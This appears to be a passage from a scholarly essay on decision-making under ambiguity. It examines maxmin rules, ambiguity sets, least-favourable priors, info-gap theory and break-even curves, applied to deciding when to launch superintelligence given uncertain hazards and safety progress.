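E_π[L] ≤ {C + ln E_0[exp(aL)]}/a

where E_0 is the average under the reference and E_π is the average under π. If the right-hand side is finite for one value of a, it limits the expected loss under every distribution in the set.

To see why the condition is also necessary, let p be the reference probability of a loss of at least x. Raising this probability to q takes a relative entropy of at most q·ln(1/p), so for small p the set includes a distribution that gives such a loss probability C/ln(1/p). The expected loss under that distribution is at least Cx/ln(1/p). If no exponential moment is finite, we can find arbitrarily large x that make x/ln(1/p) as large as we like. The worst-case expected loss is therefore unbounded, however small C is.

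A lognormal loss, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, fails the test. Suppose the loss has a median of 1 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, so the average loss is 1.65. The table uses a radius of only 0.01.

| Loss of at least | Reference probability | Probability the set allows | Resulting expected loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | about 10^−43 | 0.010% | 101 |
| 10^9 | about 10^−95 | 0.005% | 46,000 |
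| 10^12 | about 10^−168 | 0.003% | 26 million |

If the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same radius raises the expected loss only to 1.15. Weitzman counts the lognormal as fat-tailed because it has no finite exponential moment. Millner reserves the term for power-law tails, which are fatter still. The worst case over an entropy set is therefore infinite even for some losses, such as lognormal ones, that Millner wouldn't call fat-tailed.

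Some other sets keep the worst case finite under weaker conditions. With the version of Rényi divergence described earlier, which uses the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio, the loss only needs a finite variance. At a radius of 0.01, the worst case raises the lognormal's expected loss only from 1.65 to 1.87. But the worst case is still infinite if the probability of a loss above x shrinks like x^(−1.5), because that distribution has a finite average but an infinite variance.

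A Wasserstein set adds at most its radius to the expected loss if the planner measures distance by the size of the loss. If the planner instead measures distance by the logarithm of the loss, as would be natural for Weitzman's growth rates, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. This is because moving a small enough probability a long way along the logarithmic scale stays within the radius, while the loss grows exponentially with the distance moved.

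The planner can also limit the moments directly. If the average squared loss is at most M, the average loss can't exceed the square root of M. This works with any set, but the planner needs evidence for M, which depends heavily on rare extreme losses.

These results apply to the launch only if the planner's measure of loss is unbounded. Suppose V is lognormal. If the planner values success at V and catastrophe at zero, the worst case lies between zero and the expected value under the reference. If the planner instead counts catastrophe as a loss of V and success as no loss, the worst case is infinite for every date with any chance of catastrophe. The two methods rank dates identically under a single distribution, because each date's gain and loss sum to V. They can disagree under ambiguity because the average V differs across the set of distributions.

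### Guarantees that depend on the policy

Whether the worst case is finite depends on the available policies as well as the ambiguity set. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator and a firm whose new technology might be beneficial or harmful and can't be undone once developed. The firm learns more than the regulator during development and is less averse to the risks than society is. The regulator wants a rule that performs well however the firm learns.

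In a simplified example, a technology has a 60 percent chance of being beneficial, in which case each unit is worth 1 to both the firm and society. If it is harmful, each unit costs the firm 1 and society H. The firm expects to gain 0.2 per unit, so it goes ahead. Society's expected loss per unit is 3.4 if H is 10 and about 399 if H is 1,000, and it grows without limit as H grows. A regulator who permits no units guarantees a payoff of zero.

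Learning can make the problem worse. In the worst case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, the absence of bad news gradually makes the firm confident enough to keep developing the technology, but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same information. They find that even small differences in risk aversion can then lead to unboundedly poor outcomes for the regulator. Their solution is an adaptive sandbox, in which the firm can develop the technology without extra tax up to a hard limit that moves as the regulator learns more.

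*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes from the passage of time. The regulator now caps how far the technology can advance in each period, following the path they would choose if they controlled it. No rule can guarantee a better outcome, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof shows that the outcome is at least as good however else the firm might learn. Roughly, this is because a firm that favors the technology more than society does will hold back only when society would also benefit from restraint.

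The guarantee is finite even though the set of learning processes is enormous. It is also at least zero, because the regulator can keep the technology at level zero, where it has no effect. If there are finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that achieves the best guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

The 2026 model also limits the worst case in other ways, since the technology has a maximum level and payoffs change continuously with that level. The regulator knows society's payoffs and starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for measures that reduce the harm over time, which resembles the progress rate g, but the downside of waiting in their model is that it delays the benefits. A known, constant background hazard would have the same effect as their discount factor, but an unknown one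 would not, so the guarantee doesn't cover a planner who is unsure about δ.

### Moving the cut-off

Nordhaus suggests a practical test for whether tails dominate a decision. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year. It then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance soon stops changing much, the city can safely ignore the remaining earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, and the answer depends on which cut-off the city picks.

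The planner can test a launch date in the same way. With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, raising the top of the hazard range beyond 0.5 percent doesn't change the date, because the maxmin planner already launches today. The planner therefore only needs to know whether the evidence supports an upper limit below 0.5 percent, and doesn't have to decide between 1 percent and 100 percent.

For the value of a failed launch and for the entropy set around a lognormal loss, truncation replaces an infinite answer with one that depends on the cut-off. If only a failed launch can be worse than extinction, each hundredfold increase in how bad it might be adds about 230 years to the delay. For the entropy set, the worst case is a little over 100 if losses above a million are cut off, and nearly 50,000 if the cut-off is a billion.

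Evidence can sometimes justify a cut-off. Nordhaus uses temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to argue for a ceiling of about 12 °C on climate sensitivity. Millner objects to such arguments because a limit on warming doesn't necessarily limit the damage. Under the usual damage formulas, some consumption remains even if the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would really reach zero well before that, a ceiling on warming may not keep the worst case bounded.

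A planner who limits only the probabilities of catastrophe has the same problem. Physical resources limit how much good or harm the future could contain, but the delay depends on the ratio of D to V, and an equal limit on both does not limit their ratio. The planner has to judge how bad the worst use of those resources would be relative to how good a successful use would be, which is partly a moral question. In the running example, raising the ratio from 1 to 100 moves the launch from year 74 to year 270.

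## Whether the set hides probability judgments

Suppose a planner with a p0 of 20 percent and a g of 2 percent includes background hazards of up to 0.4 percent a year but excludes 0.5 percent. The maxmin date is year 9, but including 0.5 percent would move it to today. The historical record can't justify the distinction. Humanity's chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 was 72 percent if the hazard was 0.4 percent a year, and 67 percent if it was 0.5 percent. The planner must have excluded the higher figure because it seemed too implausible to include.

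A critic can fairly call this a probability judgment, and a crude one. An expected-value maximiser would probably treat the two hazards as about equally likely and let both influence the date, whereas the maxmin planner sets the date using 0.4 percent alone. The choice between these two makes little difference to value, but the record hardly does better at distinguishing 0.5 percent from 0.1 percent, which would give a delay of 72 years. Planners use ambiguity sets because they don't trust themselves to assign probabilities, so it would be a serious problem if the method depended on probabilities that nobody had stated or checked.

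### The prior behind a maxmin date

One argument that the set hides probability judgments is that a maxmin planner often launches on the same date as someone who holds particular probabilities. If expert A estimates a hazard of 0.1 percent and progress of 2 percent, and expert B estimates 1 percent and 10 percent, the maxmin planner launches in about year 12, when both experts' models give the same value.

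Let q be the probability that A is right. A planner who maximises expected value launches when further waiting no longer helps on average, which is when

q × W_A′(T) + (1 − q) × W_B′(T) = 0

where W′ is the rate at which the value changes as the launch moves later. Shortly after year 12, waiting gains 0.227 points a year if A is right and loses 0.308 points a year if B is right. These balance when q is 0.308/(0.227 + 0.308), or about 58 percent. Someone who gave A that probability would therefore choose the maxmin date. The next table shows what planners with other probabilities would do.

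| Probability that A is right | Best delay | Expected value of that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 years | 83.7 |
| 50% | 11 years | 83.3 |
| 58% | 12 years | 83.3 |
| 80% | 24 years | 83.9 |
| 95% | 58 years | 86.8 |

Before rounding, the expected value is lowest at 58 percent. In statistics, a "prior" is the probability distribution a person starts from, and the "least favourable prior" is the one under which even the best available choice does worst.

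When a box has a single worst corner, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on that corner. The planner who allows hazards from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and launches in year 9 acts as if the hazard were definitely 0.4 percent, which hardly anyone would say they believe. No other distribution on that range gives year 9, because any chance of a lower hazard makes a longer wait worthwhile.

The economist Christopher Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), recommends treating the maxmin rule as a convenient way to generate a prior, then comparing that prior with what decision-makers actually think and discarding it if it makes no sense. In the two-expert example, a planner who finds 58 percent reasonable can keep year 12, but one who would give A 95 percent on reflection would lose 3.5 points of expected value by launching then.

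The planner can also check the prior against data. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* warns that a worst-case prior can fit the data very poorly and still determine the decision. The chance of surviving since 1945 was 92 percent at A's hazard and 44 percent at B's. If the experts had not already taken this survival record into account, updating on it would turn even odds into odds of about two to one for A, and a planner who maximised expected value would launch in year 15. B's model fits the record less well than A's, but not badly enough to exclude.

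A maxmin date matches a prior only under two conditions. The set must contain its worst member, which it doesn't if the hazard has no upper limit. There must also be no lottery between dates that guarantees more than the best single date. Suppose progress is 2 percent in two models, one with a p0 of 90 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent, the other with a p0 of 10 percent and a hazard of 5 percent.

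| Launch date | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 90 |
| Year 18 | 37 | 37 |
| Year 147 | 82 | 0.1 |

Year 18 is the maxmin date, but it isn't the best date under any probabilities for the two models. Whatever the probabilities, at least one of launching today and waiting 147 years has an expected value of 45 or more. A planner who tossed a fair coin between those two dates would also guarantee an expected value of 45. If the planner can use such lotteries, the minimax theorem of game theory ensures that the maxmin choice is also best under some probabilities, but few people would want to decide when to launch superintelligence by tossing a coin. With experts A and B, no lottery improves on year 12, so the 58 percent figure still holds.

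### Why the implied prior is not a belief

The least favourable prior depends on which dates are available. If a treaty ruled out any launch after year 10, the maxmin planner would launch in year 10, and the least favourable prior would be certainty that A is right. If the hardware could not be ready before year 20, the planner would launch in year 20, and the prior would be certainty that B is right. Neither the treaty nor the hardware is evidence about which expert is right, so neither should change the planner's beliefs about them. It is therefore more natural to see the 58 percent as a by-product of the calculation than as a belief.

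Sims sees the changing prior as a defect of the rule. A person who applies the rule separately to each of a series of choices can accept a Dutch book, a collection of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone who owns a $100 bet on each colour from Ellsberg's urn B, and values each bet on its own at $30, would sell them separately for $31 each and so give up a certain $100 for $62.

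The owner can avoid the loss by considering both sales together. A planner with a single launch to make doesn't face a series of bets, but one who reconsiders every year is in a similar position to the careless seller, as Auster and Kellner's accumulating delays show. The objection is a good reason to choose a whole policy at once, but it doesn't show that the planner secretly held a prior.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that the prior behind a decision should change with the options, because no single prior can represent ignorance. In one example, a chooser knows nothing about which of three states is true. A gamble pays 3 in the first state and loses 2 in the others, while declining pays nothing. Suppose the options also include the same gamble with its prize in the second or third state. The options then treat the three states symmetrically, so each state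 gets a probability of one third. The gamble loses a third of a point on average, so the chooser should decline.

Now suppose the only other option is a gamble that pays 5 in the first state and loses 5 in the others. The second and third states give the same result under every option, so the chooser can treat them as one. The first state then gets a probability of one half, and the original gamble gains half a point on average. The chooser should therefore take it, despite knowing no more about which state is actual than in the earlier case.

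Nehring's argument supports sets of distributions more than it supports the maxmin rule. Someone who follows the argument can reverse their preference between taking the gamble and declining it when the list of options changes. The maxmin rule never allows this, because it ranks any two dates by their worst-case values regardless of the other options. Nehring considers this consistency a mistake under ambiguity and calls ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" response.

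### Telling belief from caution

Another argument is that the launch date doesn't show how much it depends on the planner's view of the world and how much on the planner's caution. With p0 kept at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, a planner who admits hazards from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and applies the maxmin rule launches in year 9. A less cautious planner, who admits hazards from 0.1 to 1 percent but gives 35 percent of the weight to the lowest expected value and the rest to the highest, also launches in year 9. So does a third planner, who has no ambiguity set and assigns a 35 percent probability to a hazard of 1 percent and a 65 percent probability to a hazard of 0.1 percent.

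With experts A and B, the planner launches in year 12 at any level of caution that gives the less favourable model 58 to 100 percent of the weight.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, show how to use a person's choices to separate the ambiguity they perceive from their attitude to it. They keep most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions but drop uncertainty aversion, so the person may like, dislike or ignore ambiguity. They call a preference between two options unambiguous if it survives mixing both with any third option in any proportion, because such a preference doesn't depend on hedging. Leaving aside technical details, there is exactly one set of distributions such that an option is unambiguously better exactly when it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

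The value of any option f that is affected by ambiguity is then

a(f) × lowest expected value + [1 − a(f)] × highest expected value

where a(f) measures the person's aversion to ambiguity for that option. A maxmin planner has an a of 1 for every option, and is therefore at least as averse to ambiguity as anyone else with the same set.

A single launch date can't distinguish a planner with a narrow range from a less cautious planner with a wide range, but several choices can. Both planners choose year 9 in this problem, but only by coincidence. If p0 were 50 percent, the first would launch in year 55 and the second in year 66.

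Even a complete record of someone's choices can leave some doubt about what they think. Ghirardato and colleagues begin with an experiment by Fox and Tversky, in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California, would pay about $41 on average for $100 bets on the temperature in San Francisco but only about $25 for similar bets on Istanbul. Suppose someone values a bet on a warm day in Istanbul and a bet on a cold day at $25 each. They may think the chance of a warm day is between 25 and 75 percent and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. Or they may have no idea of the chance, and give three quarters of the weight to the lowest expected value and a quarter to the highest. Both descriptions give the same value to every bet on whether the day is warm or cold.

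The theorem selects the narrow range with full caution because it defines the set by the person's behaviour. Ghirardato and colleagues accept that the set has no objective meaning, and that someone who notices ambiguity but disregards it will appear to perceive none.

This is a problem for an outsider who sees only the launch date. It is less of a problem for the planner, who builds the set from evidence and can state how cautious the rule is. Other people can then object to the range and the caution separately.

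### Exact edges

A third argument is that ranges are too precise for the ignorance they are supposed to express. In Buchak's example of a trip to the beach, one person thinks the chance of cold weather is between 10 and 30 percent. It is hard to justify including 30 percent but excluding 31. People who can't give one exact probability may also be unable to give the two exact endpoints that a range requires.

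The edges do affect the launch date. With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, raising the top of the hazard range from 0.40 to 0.41 percent brings the launch forward by about a year. But revising a single best estimate from 0.40 to 0.41 percent would move the date by the same amount. This sensitivity comes from the timing problem, so it is no reason to prefer one method to the other.

The objection is stronger when applied to how abruptly a possibility gains or loses influence. Suppose a planner considers hazards of 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and excludes any hazard that seems less than 1 percent likely. The planner launches today if the higher hazard seems 1.1 percent likely, but waits 72 years if it seems 0.9 percent likely. The same change in probability would move the launch date by about three months for a planner who maximised expected value.

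One defence is that people can often rank possibilities without measuring their probabilities. Suppose a planner considers hazards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent, and thinks each is at least as plausible as the next. This ranking allows equal probabilities, under which a planner maximising expected value would launch in year 3, and certainty that the hazard is 0.2 percent, under which the same planner would launch in year 39. The ranking is therefore much weaker than a prior, but it still affects the maxmin date. A maxmin planner who admits every distribution on the three hazards launches today, while one who admits only distributions that respect the ranking launches in year 3, because the worst case is then equal probabilities.

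The result depends on which hazards the planner lists. If the planner adds a hazard of 0.1 percent at the top of the ranking, the worst case gives four hazards equal probability, and the launch moves to year 13. Nehring describes the same weakness in the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that nobody can tell apart. Splitting one possibility into two changes the answer even though it adds no information.

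Nehring also describes a way to obtain a set without first choosing its edges. The economist Truman Bewley and the statistician Peter Walley showed that a set of distributions can represent a person who will compare some options but not others. The person states only the comparisons they will stand by, and if these are consistent, the set contains the distributions that agree with all of them. The comparisons therefore determine the edges, although the person may be unsure which comparisons to stand by.

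Hill's nested sets reduce the abruptness in a different way, because a planner can exclude a hazard at one level of confidence and readmit it at a higher one, though the planner still has to choose a level. These methods give good reasons for not stating exact probabilities, but all of them use judgments about what is plausible.

### Whether a set can be updated like a belief

If the set expresses something like a belief, it should change only when evidence arrives, and it should change then. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that sets of distributions fail this test when ambiguity-averse people use them.

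Their main example uses an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and a person will bet on black or red for a prize of 10. The person can first pay 3 to win the prize if the ball is yellow as well. Before betting, the person learns whether the ball is yellow. Someone who doesn't pay plans to bet on black, which has a known chance of one third. Someone who pays plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. The plan to pay has the higher guaranteed expected value, 3.67 after the fee compared with 3.33.

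Now suppose the ball is not yellow. A person who paid cannot get the money back, and has the same information and the same choice between black and red as someone who did not pay. Yet the person who paid has to bet on red to carry out the plan. If they instead update every distribution in the set, the lowest chance of red is zero and the lowest chance of black is still one third, so they bet on black and abandon the plan.

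Other researchers have proposed fixing this by having the person discard some distributions so that the original plan still looks best. In this example, someone who paid would discard every distribution in which the chance of red was below one in six, while someone who didn't pay would keep them all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the facts are the same for both people. In their view, a set that changes for reasons other than facts has little to do with what economists mean by a belief.

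They also think Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, so people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds. They then apply the habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this account, a planner has good reason to be suspicious of an estimate of p0 from a developer with a financial interest, but has no such reason to be suspicious about the odds of an asteroid strike.

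Nehring agrees that economists haven't shown why aversion to ambiguity is a rational response to it. He replies that the difficulties with updating may be genuine features of ambiguity that people have to get used to. He also points out that these difficulties come from combining a set of distributions with aversion to ambiguity. A person who prefers one option only when it is better under every distribution can update each distribution in the usual way without such reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude that approach from their criticism.

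However, unanimity rarely settles a launch date. Experts A and B agree that year 8 is better than any earlier date and that year 72 is better than any later one, but they disagree about every pair of dates in between. The planner needs another rule to choose among those dates, and the maxmin rule is one candidate. The updating problem is therefore a good objection to treating the maxmin rule as a complete account of rational choice over time, but it has less force against a planner who commits to a date. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the set hides a prior, since a hidden prior would update without trouble.

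### Stating the weights openly

A planner could answer the charge by replacing the set with a prior, but this takes far more judgments than a box does. With only five possible values each for δ, p0 and g, there are 125 combinations, so the planner has to choose 124 probabilities. The maxmin date for a box depends on three numbers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

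The count exaggerates the difference somewhat. As Sims notes, people who write down priors usually rely on conventional forms with only a few adjustable numbers. A mistake in one of the box's three numbers can also move the launch by decades, which is usually far more than a mistake in one of 124 probabilities would.

The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a compromise in 2005. The planner gives each model a weight but remains averse to ambiguity, so models in which the chosen date does badly count for more than their weights. One version scores each date as

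−q × exp[−k × W_A(T)] − (1 − q) × exp[−k × W_B(T)]

where q is again the weight on A and k measures aversion to ambiguity. With k at 0.1, a model that values a date 10 points lower than the other model does has its influence multiplied by about 2.7. With k at 0.5, the factor is about 150. The table shows the best delay for two different weights on A.

| Aversion to ambiguity (k) | 50% weight on A | 95% weight on A |
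|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 58 years |
| 0.1 | 11 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | about 12 years | 18 years |
| Unlimited | 12 years | 12 years |

With moderate aversion, other people can see how much the planner trusts each expert and how much the date depends on that trust. As the aversion grows, the weights matter less, until both planners launch on the maxmin date and it matters only whether each weight is zero or positive. The maxmin set is then the list of models with positive weights, so excluding a model is the one judgment about weights that still matters under unlimited caution.

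The weights still need support. Suppose the planner can't settle on a weight for A between 50 and 95 percent, admits every weight in that range and chooses the date with the highest worst-case expected value. The planner launches in year 12 again, because the range includes 58 percent. To get a later date, the planner would have to move the lower end above 58 percent, and that boundary would raise the same questions as the top of the hazard range. Weighting the models makes the probability judgment visible only if the planner states specific weights, since a range of weights hides it in the choice of endpoints.

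### Where the charge succeeds

A maxmin planner decides which values are plausible enough to include in the set, and that decision can determine the date. This doesn't mean the planner secretly believes the least favourable prior, because that prior changes when the available dates do.

The charge that the set hides probability judgments is weaker when strong evidence supports excluding a value. Humanity's long survival record excludes a natural hazard of 0.5 percent a year by any standard that people have seriously proposed. No comparable record exists for human-made hazards, p0 or g, so the charge applies fully to their ranges, and calling the numbers "possible" instead of "probable" does not answer it.

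The set hides probability judgments only if the planner doesn't explain them. If a planner writes that they excluded 0.5 percent because it exceeds nearly all published estimates, others can criticise that judgment. They can do so more effectively if the planner also reports how far the bound could move before the decision changed.

The assumptions that the planner never varies are easier to overlook. Sims complains that economists who used worst-case methods for monetary policy allowed for small errors in their models' coefficients while ignoring much larger uncertainties. All three applied papers he discusses left out the zero lower limit on interest rates, even though he considered deflation that central banks couldn't control one of the main dangers. He worries that talk of robustness may lead people to pay less attention to such uncertainties.

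A launch planner can make the same mistake by carefully defending a hazard range without mentioning the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce V. The planner might report a delay of 39 years, although a fall in V of 0.2 percent a year would cut it to nine.

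## How wide the set can be before the verdict changes

A maxmin launch date can depend on a boundary that the planner can barely defend, such as whether to admit a background hazard of 0.5 percent a year. It is often easier to pick two launch dates, find the parameter values at which they are equally good, and ask whether the evidence rules out everything on the far side of those values. If it does, the exact boundary of the set doesn't affect the choice between the two dates.

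### A break-even curve for a ten-year delay

Suppose the choice is between launching now and waiting ten years. With p0 at 20 percent and V at 100, launching now is worth 80. Setting W(10) equal to 80 and solving for the hazard gives the break-even value

δ* = (1/10) × ln[(1 − 0.2·exp(−10g))/0.8]

Waiting is better than launching now if the hazard is below δ*, and worse if it is above. For any other initial risk p0, 0.2 becomes p0 and 0.8 becomes 1 − p0. The table gives illustrative annual break-even hazards.

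| Progress rate g per year | p0 = 5% | p0 = 20% | p0 = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.91% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 0.44% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 0.20% | 0.94% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.33% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.51% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

The hazard in the middle column rises quickly from zero as g increases, then levels off towards 2.2 percent. It can't go higher because ten years of research can remove at most the initial 20 points of risk, and a hazard above 2.2 percent would create more than a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe during those years.

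Readers can plot their own estimates on the graph to see which side of the curve they fall on. Someone who accepts Ord's figure of 0.09 percent for risks other than AI, and thinks g is 2 percent, is well below the curve. The hazard could be almost five times higher before launching now became the better choice. Someone who takes 0.23 percent from the 2008 survey and thinks g is 1 percent is almost exactly on the curve. At Ord's hazard, waiting is better as long as g is above 0.37 percent a year. Gan's productivity bound is a similar threshold for progress, but it marks where a regulator's promises fail rather than where two launch dates are equally good.

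If p0 is known, launching now is worth 80 under every model, so a maxmin planner waits only if the whole ambiguity set lies below the curve. The models of the earlier experts A (a hazard of 0.1 percent and progress of 2 percent) and B (1 percent and 10 percent) both lie below it. The planner can add any number of other models below the curve and still wait. But the worst corner of the box built from A's and B's views, with a hazard of 1 percent and progress of 2 percent, lies above the curve, so including it would change the verdict.

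The break-even hazard also depends on which delay the planner compares with launching now. With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, the break-even hazard is 0.49 percent for a one-year delay, 0.32 percent for 40 years and 0.20 percent for a century. A planner who can't rule out hazards of up to 0.4 percent would therefore accept a ten-year delay but reject a 40-year one. Someone who wanted an early launch could make it look good by comparing it only with a very long delay, so it matters who chose the options.

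The planner still has to judge whether a hazard above 0.44 percent is plausible. So the objection about hidden probability judgments still applies, but the judgment is now about a single threshold.

### Two published calculations

GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), a blog post about the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's thinking, examines whether faster progress in AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction. It uses the 2008 survey's estimates of a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. It spreads the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, at about 0.16 points a year, and assumes that safe advanced AI would end the non-AI risks.

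If AI arrives a year early, the world avoids 0.16 percentage points of other risk. The earlier arrival is therefore harmful only if losing a year of preparation raises the risk from AI from 5 percent to more than about 5.16 percent, a relative increase of 3.3 percent. If AI arrives five years early, the break-even relative increase is 16.5 percent.

The post doesn't estimate the actual increase in risk, because its author couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. In its example, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, and the verdict depends on how that reduction is spread over the years. If the risk fell by the same amount each year, it would fall by 0.125 percentage points a year, which is less than the break-even value of 0.16, so faster AI would make the world safer. If it fell by the same proportion each year, losing one year would raise it by 3.5 percent,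 which is just above break-even, so faster AI would be slightly harmful.

The result is even more sensitive to how large the risk from AI is compared with all other risks. The break-even increase for one year is 11.8 percent if the AI risk is a tenth as large as the other risks combined, 1.2 percent if the two are equal, and 0.12 percent if the AI risk is ten times as large. Brian Tomasik, commenting on the post, put the ratio close to ten and concluded from the model that AI should not be sped up. GiveWell has little confidence in the survey's estimates and calls the net effect unclear. The 5 percent figure presumably also depends on an assumed arrival date and amount of preparation, both of which faster progress would change.

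McAleese makes a similar calculation with a guessed initial AI risk of 50 percent that falls by about one percentage point a year, and concludes that delay reduces total risk unless other risks add more than about 1 percent a year. The threshold should be about 2 percent, because a background catastrophe destroys a good future only in the half of cases where the launch would have succeeded. Adding the risks together ignores this overlap, which matters little when the risk from AI is 5 percent but a lot when it is 50 percent.

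Clancy uses break-even values to decide whether science as a whole is worth its dangers. In the model, if science pauses for a year, biotechnology that makes mass killing easier arrives a year later. The pause also lowers future people's income by 0.25 percent and reduces the usual improvement in their health, though these losses begin only after 74 years, because discoveries take that long to reach the average person. Clancy discounts the future by 2 percent a year to account for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide.

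A simplified version counts only a child, born just as the danger begins, and a grandchild. An extra year of danger with a death rate of d threatens both lives, so the expected loss is 2d lives. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 percent better through income and 0.261 percent better through health. The gain equals the loss when d is about 0.2 percent. This break-even rate is 0.15 percent in the full model and 0.13 percent in a version with more realistic assumptions about health. The tournament forecasts described earlier imply lower death rates, 0.002 percent for superforecasters and 0.04 percent for specialists, so the benefits of science outweigh the danger whichever group is right.

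The break-even death rate is less sensitive to the assumptions than the estimated benefit of science is. Clancy compares the benefit of spending a dollar on science with that of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The more realistic assumptions cut this ratio from 331 to 69 but lower the break-even death rate by only 15 percent, partly because they also make the benefits of a pause temporary.

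The risk of extinction makes the verdict much less secure. Clancy asks how valuable the long-run future would have to be, in years of the present world's wellbeing, for a pause to be worthwhile. At the superforecasters' extinction rate, the answer is between 19,000 and 91,000 years, depending on the health assumptions. At the specialists' rate, it is between 95 and 472 years. Many people would accept that the future is worth more than 500 such years but hesitate over 91,000, so it matters a great deal which group is right.

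Under some assumptions about timing, there is no break-even value. If scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, a pause doesn't delay the danger, and science is worth continuing at any death rate short of 100 percent. Clancy gives the specialists a one in four chance of being right, then halves this to allow for the chance that a pause would come too late, and halves it again for the chance that faster science would end the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. A small chance of a very large loss could still outweigh the benefits, but Clancy is reluctant to multiply the two because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

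### How wrong a best guess can be

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in books published in 2001 and 2006, turns this kind of reasoning into a rule for choosing. The planner states a requirement and a best estimate, then measures how far the estimate can be wrong before each option fails the requirement. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* writes the measure as

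α(d, û) = max{α ≥ 0: r(d, u) ≥ r*, for every u in U(α, û)}

Let d be an option, û the best estimate of the unknown quantities u, and U(α, û) the set of all values of u within an error of α from that estimate. The option's result is r(d, u), and the requirement is r*. The planner picks the option that meets the requirement for every u in U(α, û) at the largest α.

Suppose that only the hazard is uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.2 percent, and that p0 is 20 percent and g is 2 percent. The date that tolerates the largest error depends on how much the planner demands.

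| Required value | Most robust delay | Highest hazard it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 39 years | 0.20% |
| 83 | 32 years | 0.23% |
| 82 | 25 years | 0.28% |
| 81 | 16 years | 0.34% |

A planner who demands 84 gets the best date for the estimated hazard but has almost no room for error. One who settles for 81 launches much sooner and still gets 81 if the hazard is about two thirds higher than estimated. A maxmin planner whose hazard range ended at the value in the last column would choose the same date. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, proves this equivalence in general, and shows that the info-gap measure is a simple case of Wald's rule and the same as an older measure called the radius of stability.

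Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that the measure is local. The *guided tour* on Sniedovich's website argues that info-gap theory is supposed to provide robustness against severe uncertainty but provides it only near a poor estimate. Suppose the planner requires a value of at least 75 and allows the same percentage error in p0 and δ. With best estimates of 20 percent and 0.2 percent, launching now meets the requirement until the true values are 25 percent above the estimates, and waiting ten years meets it until they are about 40 percent above, so the rule recommends waiting. But a 40 percent error raises the hazard only to 0.28 percent. The calculation therefore leaves out a hazard of 2 percent, at which waiting ten years is worth just 68 even if p0 is right.

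One reply is that the search has no preset limit and continues outward until the option fails, so the planner never has to name a worst case. Burgman also replied in 2008, accusing Sniedovich of misrepresenting the decision problems that conservation biologists and ecologists face. Sniedovich answers in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* that a worst-case analysis around an estimate does not account for the size of the whole region of uncertainty. In the example, the planner gets the same recommendation whether the highest possible hazard is 0.3 percent or 3 percent.

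The philosopher Jan Sprenger summarised the criticism as an objection to relying on a specific estimate, but Sniedovich (2011) rejects that reading in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. An estimate does little harm if the planner also examines values far from it. For natural hazards, where the survival record keeps errors fairly small, a local search may be enough. A local search is much harder to defend for engineered pandemics, where specialists and superforecasters disagree widely. A break-even curve avoids the problem because it covers every combination of δ and g and needs no best guess.

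### Settling for acceptable results

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a related rule called robust satisficing. It favours options that perform acceptably across as wide a range of models as possible, even if they are best in none. The rule is associated with Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND in which analysts simulate many possible futures and look for the conditions under which a plan fails.

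In one application from 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for energy-efficient technology. They assembled 1,611 plausible combinations of parameter values and mapped which policy was better, with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions on the other. The combination of tax and subsidies was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. The border between the two regions of the map is a break-even curve.

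Mogensen and Thorstad attribute the appeal of robust satisficing to how it treats disagreement. They compare an ambiguity set to a committee. The maxmin rule lets the most pessimistic member decide even if everyone else disagrees, whereas under robust satisficing the choice depends on how many members find each option acceptable.

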